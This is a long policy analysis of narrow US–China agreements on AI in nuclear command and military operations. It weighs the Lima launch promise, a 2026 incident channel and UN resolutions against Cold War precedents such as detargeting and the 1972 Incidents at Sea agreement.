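A commitment is a useful signal of sincerity when sincere governments are much more willing to make it than insincere ones. Opening the command system to inspectors would demand a great deal of any government, but it would be a poor signal because sincere governments would refuse almost as often as insincere ones. A law against automated launch, such as the one in the Senate committee's draft defense act, looks more promising because it would barely constrain a president who has no wish to automate launch but would obstruct one who does. China has no close equivalent because no independent legislature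 or court could hold its leadership to such a law.

Scholars disagree about how often a suitable signal exists. Some realists think governments must assume the worst about each other whatever they do, while others think a well-meaning government can always find a step that gives up enough to be believed but is not too dangerous to take. Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted that there was little empirical work on when such reassurance succeeds.

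*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, which applies its argument to relations between the United States and China, points out that hostile governments will also cooperate if the reward is large enough. Suppose Washington offered to loosen its chip controls in return for the costly step, and 90% of sincere governments and 50% of insincere ones then took it. Washington would get the step far more often, but afterward it would be about 94% confident that China was sincere, instead of 98%. It might still prefer that bargain, since it mainly wants China to behave safely, but it could not also treat the behavior as strong evidence of good intentions.

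The Lima promise may not have been easy for China to make. Beijing had recently stayed out of the Seoul declaration, and the two governments had reached no agreement at their summit a year earlier. If the promise had required no concession, China could have made it sooner. Suppose that only 70% of insincere governments would sign. A signature would then raise Washington's confidence to about 93%, which is better but still a modest gain. The delay is also weak evidence that the promise was hard to make, because a government may hold back an easy promise to get something in return.

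A leader's statement can also be evidence of intentions if other people spend money because of it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes leaders who announce that they intend to cooperate, and companies that then make expensive changes to their business. A leader who planned to cheat would be reluctant to mislead those companies. Something similar could happen if a military promised to keep its warning sensors independent and its contractors built separate software for each. The launch promise gives nobody a reason to make such an investment, because the people and procedures it protects are already in place.

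### When both governments want the same thing

In the example so far, intentions have been fixed and hidden. But a government's choice can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. The table gives invented payoffs for deciding whether to automate nuclear launch. The American payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | China keeps human control | China automates |
|---|---|---|
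| **United States keeps human control** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States automates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both keep people in control. Neither gains by automating alone, because doing so adds the risk of an accidental war. But each would automate if it expected the other to, because it fears relying on slow human decisions against a rival's fast machines.

With these payoffs, the United States should keep human control as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that China will too. At 90% confidence, human control is worth 3.6 on average and automation 2.9. If rumors of a Chinese automatic launch system lowered that confidence to 60%, human control would be worth 2.4 and automation 2.6, so the United States would automate. China could then automate for the same reason, even though both countries would have preferred to keep human control.

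Here an agreement could be useful even if it revealed nothing about either government's character. It gives both governments a public expectation to refer back to and an obvious question to ask when a rumor appears. Downs and colleagues allow for this, since their warning about enforcement concerns prisoners' dilemmas, in which everybody is tempted to cheat. They distinguish these from coordination games, in which nobody gains by cheating.

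The promise would not help much if the rumor were true. A government that had secretly automated would still want its rival to keep people in control, since its own payoff would then be 3 instead of 2, and it would sign a promise to encourage this. A signature can therefore help restore confidence that has fallen for no good reason, but it shouldn't restore confidence that has fallen because of real evidence.

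If being the only one to automate were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoners' dilemma, and each side would automate whatever it expected the other to do. The lower figure seems more realistic for nuclear launch, because leaders have little use for automated launch. The advantage of speed could plausibly be large enough to create a prisoners' dilemma for cyber tools or unmanned ships that have to fight while jammed. Bessent's rule on major military action covers more of these cases than the Lima sentence does.

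A hotline comes closest to pure coordination, because both governments want messages to reach the right office. They need to agree only on where to send messages, which language to use and how to authenticate them, and they can do this without trusting each other. Trust matters only when one government has to decide whether to believe what the other has said.

Several people who work on these agreements defend them on similar grounds. In the Washington debate, Lonergan judges the AI dialogue and incident channel by whether they help the rivals understand and reach each other more easily, and so does not count the lack of enforcement against them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that serious talks require self-interest on both sides but not mutual trust. It reasons that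 the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI system could threaten this.

Xiao is less sure that an agreement can come before trust. She thinks the two countries can cooperate on AI safety while they distrust each other, but she expects official talks to make meaningful progress only with "a minimum level of mutual confidence". In a reply to Sisson, she adds that confidence-building on AI requires both countries to get beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. If she is right, a narrow agreement needs some of the trust that it is supposed to create. An agreement may still be possible, since the first steps may need very little trust. But this dependence on trust suggests that such agreements are most fragile when a crisis is near.

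### Whether signing changes what governments do

Governments that sign a treaty may behave well because they signed it, which would weaken the first step in the skeptics' argument. Political scientists say a treaty "screens" if it attracts governments that were already willing to comply, and "constrains" if it makes governments comply more than they otherwise would.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for international transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005) reexamined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70%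 to 31%, starting about four years before they signed.

Much of the improvement therefore came before the promise. Von Stein argues that comparing signers with other countries is like testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. If only the sick take it, the drug may look harmful even if it works. After adjusting for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as political will, von Stein concluded that the promise had little effect of its own.

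Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, responded that even von Stein's own estimate of 13 percentage points was not negligible. They traced much of the gap between the two estimates to other statistical choices, such as how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions. When they matched signers with similar countries that had not signed, only a small fall remained in the years before signing, from 70.5% to 65.9%.

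Simmons and Hopkins argue more generally that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may sign intending to comply and later face a temptation it did not foresee. Because it has staked its reputation, it will try harder to resist than a government that never signed. They also think a treaty may improve behavior before signing, because a sensible government makes sure it can keep a promise before making it.

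This is a good reply, but it applies poorly to the AI agreements. Simmons and Hopkins rely on the effort of ratifying a treaty. A government has to assemble political support, including from people who want to constrain it, which discourages insincere signers and makes backing out embarrassing. No legislature voted on the Lima sentence, and the Shenzhen rule does not even have an agreed text that a government could be accused of abandoning.

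The timing also looks more like screening. Washington adopted its policy on human control in 2022, two years before Lima, and there is no sign that it did so to prepare for a promise to China. Nothing comparable is public about China. Researchers could not repeat the IMF study for nuclear launch, because payment restrictions are recorded every year, while evidence of a government's readiness to delegate a launch would emerge perhaps once.

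### Officials, offices and definitions

A promise can affect decisions inside a government even if the rival learns nothing from it. An official could cite the Lima promise, for example, to argue against automating launch. This is Simmons and Hopkins' constraint on a smaller scale, and it would be strongest in a government whose next leader cares about being consistent with the last one. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this effect, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence either way.

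Contacts between the two bureaucracies should be easier to observe. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research organization, argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency arises. Godek and Elmgren find that dialogues between the two countries can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

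Unofficial contacts show that this can work. According to an essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Track II talks have continued quietly through several years of worsening relations, on topics ranging from terminology to confidence-building measures. The official record is much thinner, and neither government has named the office that will run the incident channel.

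The first contacts may also involve the wrong people for military purposes. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a November speech in which Bessent proposed that the two sides exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That would bring together people who evaluate commercial AI. They might come to trust each other's professional judgment without meeting anyone who works on early warning.

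The two governments may want different things from such meetings. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is strong in Washington, where critics ask what the United States gets from talking, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats who don't know any technical secrets. Sending them would make the meetings safer but much less useful.

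A narrow agreement could also establish shared terms for a harder one. Godek and Elmgren make shared definitions the first task of their proposed dialogue. Sun Chenghao offers the most developed Chinese version of this idea in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of Chinese experts' views from May 2026. He proposes extending the Lima promise to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and bringing it into United Nations talks. He would also make it more detailed, adding working procedures for assessing and controlling risk and "red lines" that both governments could accept. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the red lines would have to separate acceptable uses from dangerous ones.

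Sun's plan treats Lima as a first draft, which is probably the best use for it. But a shared phrase can hide a disagreement. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares how the two governments used "strategic stability" after the May summit. Washington meant manageable competition and practical deals, while Beijing's version included respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan. "Human control" could hide a similar disagreement if officials keep repeating it without discussing hard cases such as automatic retaliation.

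Better definitions would help two governments write a rule on AI in early warning, but would not give them a way to catch or punish a violator. Downs and colleagues found that when world trade rules became stricter, governments also made retaliation against violators faster and more automatic.

### How a floor could do harm

A narrow agreement that achieved nothing would only waste some officials' time, but harsher critics think such an agreement could leave the United States and China worse off than having none.

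One danger is false reassurance. In the numerical example, the chance that Beijing is insincere is about 9.5% after it signs an agreement and 1.8% after it takes a costly step. An official who treated the two as equivalent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. In practice, an official seems more likely to believe correctly that both countries will keep people in charge of launch, but wrongly conclude that AI is therefore no longer a nuclear danger. A legislature that thought so might cut funding for a second, independent warning system. Governments could reduce this risk by saying clearly what a promise does not cover, but after a summit leaders usually prefer to make an achievement sound larger.

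Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative American think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg argue more broadly against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on any AI agreement while American law obliges the United States to comply. They call multilateral AI governance frameworks "a diversion at best" and would rather deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Their paper is about limits on AI in general, and it was published in July 2026, before the governments agreed on the incident channel.

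Their argument is weak against the launch promise. The United States does not want an automatic launch system, so it would lose nothing by keeping the promise even if China broke it. Such a shallow agreement reveals little about the other side, but it is also hard to exploit. The argument is much stronger against a ban on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command. American cyber units would have to follow the ban under lawyers' oversight, and Washington might never learn whether their Chinese counterparts did the same. The criticism therefore gets stronger as the rules become more useful, and supporters of deeper agreements will have to answer it.

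Other critics fear that easy talks will replace hard ones. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress said the American idea that AI laboratories should police themselves was not enough. It wanted the two governments to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced AI. It still supported narrow steps. Its list of goals began with an "AI red phone", and it suggested starting with a narrow definition of a genuine security threat, which the two sides could widen later. Chinese state television had also called for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition.

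An easy agreement can displace a harder one only if the harder one was achievable, and a general slowdown probably wasn't. On 8 September Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and he made no commitment to slow down in his November speech either. Displacement is a more realistic worry for nuclear matters, because a president who has just announced a major achievement on military AI has less reason to spend the next summit on satellite software.

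Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) predicts the opposite. It argues that concern about AI is one of the few sources of momentum left, now that New START is gone and a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has ended, in May, without an agreed document. Work on other nuclear risks might "piggyback" on that concern. It also argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough that an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. The evidence so far is mixed. Almost two years passed between Lima and the next AI agreement, but the three-power declaration in Shenzhen did at least promise a dialogue on nuclear risks.

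The remaining danger is that one side uses the narrow agreement as a bargaining chip. Liu describes the trade and investment boards that came out of the May summit as a "repeatable bargaining table", and warns that Beijing could use the investment board to press for looser American restrictions. An AI dialogue could serve the same purpose. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. This is sensible if the goal is a productive session, but a critic in Washington would call it a concession made just to hold the talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the Chinese experts in the May collection, says more bluntly that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also does not want AI security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models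 or the movement of researchers.

Washington has not visibly made such a concession. It kept chip controls out of the September proposal, as Stanciuc reported, and it moved to tighten them in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The greater risk may be that Beijing will suspend the AI talks in protest at the next restriction and stop using the incident channel as well. China has refused military contacts over political disputes before.

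The two governments could guard against this by agreeing to keep the channel open and staffed even when the dialogue is suspended. A government that wants the line for emergencies would give up very little by agreeing, while one that wants to use it as leverage would give up a good deal. By Kydd's standard, this promise would therefore be more informative than the one about launch.

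## What earlier minimal agreements led to

The United States has made minimal security agreements with Moscow and Beijing for more than fifty years, long enough to judge the results. Some were promises about nuclear weapons that, like the Lima sentence, required almost nothing of either side. Others set rules for how captains and pilots should behave when they met a rival at sea, which is closer to what a useful rule on cyber tools would have to do.

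### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. This was easy to do because a missile flies to whatever coordinates are in its guidance computer. American crews aimed their land-based missiles at the open ocean, and the Russians said they had removed their missiles' targets.

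The pledge was just as easy to undo. Bruce Blair and two colleagues wrote in Scientific American in 1997 that crews could reload the wartime targets within seconds. The pledge reduced one risk a little, because an American missile launched by accident would probably land in the sea. But Blair and his colleagues said a Russian missile launched by accident would switch back to its wartime target, so the Americans did not get even that benefit.

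Clinton made much of the detargeting pledge, telling Congress on 24 January 1995 that "not a single Russian missile is pointed at the children of America". The next morning, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The coordinates in the missiles' guidance computers had no bearing on the alarm. Both countries could still fire within minutes and Russia's warning network could still make mistakes, so the pledge had hardly reduced the danger that Clinton had described as over.

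Clinton and Jiang Zemin made the same de-targeting pledge in June 1998. China had wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States refused, and the two sides settled for de-targeting. The pledge required even less of China than of Russia, since most Chinese warheads were probably not mounted on missiles. Eleven months later, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington. The pledge led to no nuclear agreement between the two countries.

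The United States and Russia later took a more useful step because both feared a computer failure. In 1999 their militaries worried that the change of date to 2000 would upset old computers and corrupt their warning data. Russian officers spent the New Year at an Air Force base in Colorado, watching American warning data beside American officers, so that they could explain any false alarm on the spot. The de-targeting pledge had not brought the two countries' officers together in this way in five years. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent center of this kind in Moscow, but by then the scare was over, and the center never opened.

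### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

On 3 January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also repeated that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state. The statement did not require any of the five to change its forces or plans.

Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. President Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days after the invasion he ordered his nuclear forces to a higher level of readiness. Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow. A year later Russia suspended its participation in New START. China continued the fastest nuclear buildup in its history.

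The statement may have given other governments something to quote to Moscow, though they would have had good reason to warn Putin without it. In November 2022 G20 leaders declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", and American officials later said that Chinese and Indian warnings had helped to restrain him.

The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" was followed by a major arms treaty in the 1980s but led nowhere in 2022. What followed depended on what the leaders wanted at the time, which the statement did little to change. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in Geneva in November 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles. Arms negotiators had already gone back to work eight months before the two leaders met, and Gorbachev badly wanted to spend less on weapons. When five nuclear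 powers repeated the statement in January 2022, officials were also already talking, but Russia, one of the five, was about to invade Ukraine.

The two leaders and Putin repeated it in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The record of earlier agreements gives no reason to expect much from the repetition, but the dialogue could achieve more if it happens.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

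In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and pointed guns at each other. The American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. Either navy could have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

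The two navies negotiated an agreement, which the American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed in Moscow in May 1972. Ships had to obey the international rules against collisions and use shared signals to announce what they were about to do. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots had to use the greatest caution near the other side's ships and could not practice attacks on them. Each government had to give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail.

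The agreement also did not set a minimum distance. The Soviets had wanted one, but the Americans refused because it would have made surveillance harder. Ships following others only had to stay far enough away not to "embarrass or endanger" them, a standard about as vague as "human control". But the agreement also required the two navies to meet every year, and at those meetings admirals reviewed actual encounters, often with photographs. A captain who came too close knew that his conduct might be discussed in front of his own superiors. Over the years, both navies learned fairly well what the vague words meant.

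Conduct seems to have improved. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist who studied the agreement in 1985, cited American figures of more than 100 dangerous incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983, even though the Soviet navy was by then spending far more time in distant waters. The figures come from only one side, and they don't show how much of the fall was due to the agreement. Relations had improved in the early 1970s, and both navies had their own reasons to prevent damage to their ships and occasional deaths.

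The early 1980s were a harder test because relations were very poor. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A meeting was delayed in 1985 after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but the meetings continued. The rules did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. The two governments published a common interpretation of that right the following year.

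A 1973 protocol extended the protection of the 1972 rules to civilian ships. A 1989 agreement covered a wider range of dangerous military activities, including the use of lasers and interference with command networks. The Soviet Union also signed its own versions of the rules with several of America's allies. The 1972 rules led to more agreements on preventing accidents, but not to limits on naval weapons, which the Soviets wanted and the American navy firmly opposed.

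### The same rules off the Chinese coast

Washington tried to repeat this success with Beijing. In January 1998 the two defense ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea. The agreement provided for annual meetings but set no rules for ships and aircraft. The talks started badly because the Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft should behave when they met, while the Chinese wanted to discuss why the United States was spying near China at all. The consultations had been running for three years when the American spy plane and the Chinese fighter collided near Hainan.

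The United States and China set rules for encounters between ships in a November 2014 memorandum and added a section on aircraft in September 2015. The rules are voluntary and draw on the same ideas as the 1972 agreement. Crews should keep a safe distance, say by radio what they intend to do, and avoid simulated attacks. For some years American officers described most encounters as safe, with exceptions such as in 2018, when a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS *Decatur*.

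Conduct in the air then became much worse. In its 2023 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous ten years combined. The yearly average rose at least fivefold, from below 18 to about 90. In December 2022, a Chinese fighter flew within about 20 feet of an American surveillance plane. The Pentagon's count reflects American judgments of what was risky, and Beijing blames the number of American flights near its coast. But a change in counting is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

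Beijing also stopped the consultations when it was angry. It skipped a meeting in December 2020 and suspended the talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. After Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts, American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts of their aircraft, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. The rules had been in force the whole time, so how dangerously pilots flew seems to have depended on what their leaders wanted and very little on the text.

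The Soviet and Chinese cases differ in who benefits from safety at sea. American and Soviet ships followed each other all over the world, so both navies wanted to sail without being rammed. Off the Chinese coast, the Americans have more to gain from safety, and Beijing sees some advantage in making encounters unpleasant. AI accidents should be more like the Soviet case, because either country could cause them.

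The table also shows whether the other side could see a breach and whether the people who had to follow the rule met to discuss it, because both help explain the results.

| Agreement | Could the other side see a breach? | Regular meetings of practitioners | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-targeting, 1994 and 1998 | No | None | Almost none |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yearly, even in bad times | Fewer dangerous incidents |
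| Five-power statement, 2022 | Threats and alerts, yes | Diplomats only | None visible |
| US–China encounter rules, 2014 | Yes | Suspended in political disputes | Worse after 2021, better after late 2023 |
| Lima sentence, 2024 | No | None | None known |

The Lima agreement looks most like de-targeting. The incident channel could become more like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but only if the officers and engineers who handle incidents meet regularly to review them.

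### The same principle in front of other countries

After the Lima meeting, Washington and Beijing had several chances to repeat in public what they had promised in private, which should not be hard for a government that meant its promise.

In September 2024, two months before Lima, about 60 countries endorsed the final document of a conference on military AI in Seoul, including the United States, Britain and France. China did not. The document called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, the broad wording the United States had used in 2022. The Lima sentence was narrower, and the United States may have won China's agreement to it by asking for less than the Seoul document had.

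The next conference took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain and France, endorsed its document, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. China did not endorse it, and neither did the United States, which, unlike China, had supported the principle in Seoul.

The United States has also retreated at the United Nations. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee approved a mild resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the committee approved a similar text by 166 to 5, but the United States voted against it. It said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology,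 according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China did not vote against the text in either year.

Mexico proposed a second resolution in 2025, on AI in nuclear command. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the Lima sentence in its preamble and urges other states to make "similar explicit declarations". It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also asks nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use and, if they wish, to tell other countries how they carry out those policies.

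The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, although it cited a US promise as an example, and China abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, gives the reasons. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia voted no because it thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan, which abstained, said the text did not account for differences in how nuclear powers run their systems and how much they disclose.

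The objection about benefits is partly accurate, because the only opportunities the resolution mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification. The resolution also requires more than the Lima agreement did, because it covers command systems as a whole. A government could vote no and still sincerely intend to keep a person in charge of the launch decision, so the votes are not evidence that either country has gone back on its promise.

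The votes do show how narrow the promise is. US policy from 2022 already covered most of what the resolution called for, so the United States seems to have objected mainly to the UN setting rules for AI. China had argued in Geneva in 2024 that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, yet it abstained on the resolution, which addressed the most dangerous use of AI.

Other countries have continued to ask all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons did so at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

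The rule that Bessent described after Shenzhen was tested even sooner. In the same week, governments at UN talks on autonomous weapons settled for a weak agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks gave Washington a chance to turn its understanding with Xi into a firmer commitment, if it had wanted one, though it can consistently want human involvement in major operations and reject a treaty on the subject.

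### Britain, France and Russia

Britain and France did not need to adopt the Lima promise because they had made a broader one with the United States in 2022. The UN resolution records the 2022 promise as their "long-standing policy".

The Lima promise could have added most in Russia, given the history of Perimeter, but Russia has not joined it and voted against both UN resolutions in 2025. Russia argues that the nuclear powers should talk first. That argument is less convincing because there is no public sign that any five-power discussion has produced anything on AI.

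### Nuclear talks and nuclear forces

Sullivan had hoped to build on the sentence agreed in Lima. But Beijing had broken off a new dialogue on nuclear arms control in July 2024, after a single round, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and the Lima meeting did not revive it. The next public promise of nuclear talks involving both countries came in the Shenzhen declaration, two years after Lima, and those talks have no date.

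Perry World House concludes, however, that nuclear-armed states are putting their effort into deterrence rather than cooperation. The changes it lists from 2026 include France's announcement that it would enlarge its arsenal and China's July test of a long-range missile over the Pacific, only the third such test since the 1980s.

The American nuclear command also expanded its use of AI. In October 2024, a month before Lima, its commander said that AI would give "decision advantage" and spoke of integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyze large streams of data. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quoted both in a July 2026 speech as signs of growing danger. Neither statement conflicts with the Lima promise, since analyzing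 data is not deciding to launch. But nothing suggests that the promise made the command more cautious about using AI for warnings and advice before a launch decision. Su and colleagues noted in 2025 that states had still not defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

The clearest trace of the Lima agreement is in a UN resolution that neither the United States nor China supported. This is a modest result, but Mexico could quote both countries in favor of a principle, and 118 governments then voted for a more demanding version of it.

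### Did Lima lead to the agreements of 2026?

A defender of small steps would point out that the 2026 agreements went further than the sentence agreed in Lima, as Sullivan had hoped. Lonergan notes that China's September 2026 readout, which says AI "must be kept under human control", echoes the promise made in Lima.

The similar wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because China was using the phrase more than a year before Lima. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Xi used almost the same words in Shenzhen. He may have been repeating his own government's formula each time, including in Lima.

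Biden's advisers negotiated the Lima sentence as a nuclear risk issue, while Trump's team handed the 2026 talks to economic officials.

Alarm over new models explains the timing of the channel better than the Lima promise about nuclear launch does. Almost nothing happened for eighteen months after Lima. The talks resumed in May 2026, when Bessent was worried that criminals might get hold of the newest models, and the governments announced the channel four months later, after the attack on Hugging Face. The Lima promise doesn't address criminals' access to models or attacks of that kind.

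The alarm was mostly American, though. The May summit produced a discussion of shared safety standards but no agreement on them, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, and Beijing dismissed the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. China may have agreed to the channel mainly because it wanted a calmer relationship, as it probably had in Geneva. Frequent summits also helped, because leaders who meet need something to announce. Trump and Xi met three times in seven months, and every US–China commitment on AI since 2023, apart from the plan for another round after Geneva, has come out of a meeting between the two countries' presidents.

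A rough test of the two explanations is to remove each cause in turn. Without the Lima promise, Bessent would still have had the same new models to worry about and the same counterpart to call, so the incident channel would probably still exist. But the Trump administration had ignored AI talks for over a year, and there is little reason to think it would have returned to them without the new models.

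The Shenzhen rule is harder to explain by alarm alone. Fear of criminals with stolen models leads naturally to warnings and shared testing practices, but less naturally to a rule about how the two militaries start operations. The Lima promise may have made the wording easier to reach, because it had shown that China would accept a sentence about AI and weapons if the United States was the only other party. It probably did not make either government want the rule, and no official has said publicly that the rule grew out of the earlier promise.

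If alarm produced the 2026 agreements, they may not outlast it. The joint warning center in Moscow lost its urgency once computers had come through the Y2K date change. Worry about AI should last longer, since new models keep arriving, but a president can lose interest well before the danger passes. The navies' talks lasted because the 1972 agreement required them to meet every year, whatever else was happening. The September texts committed the two governments to only one further exchange, in November.
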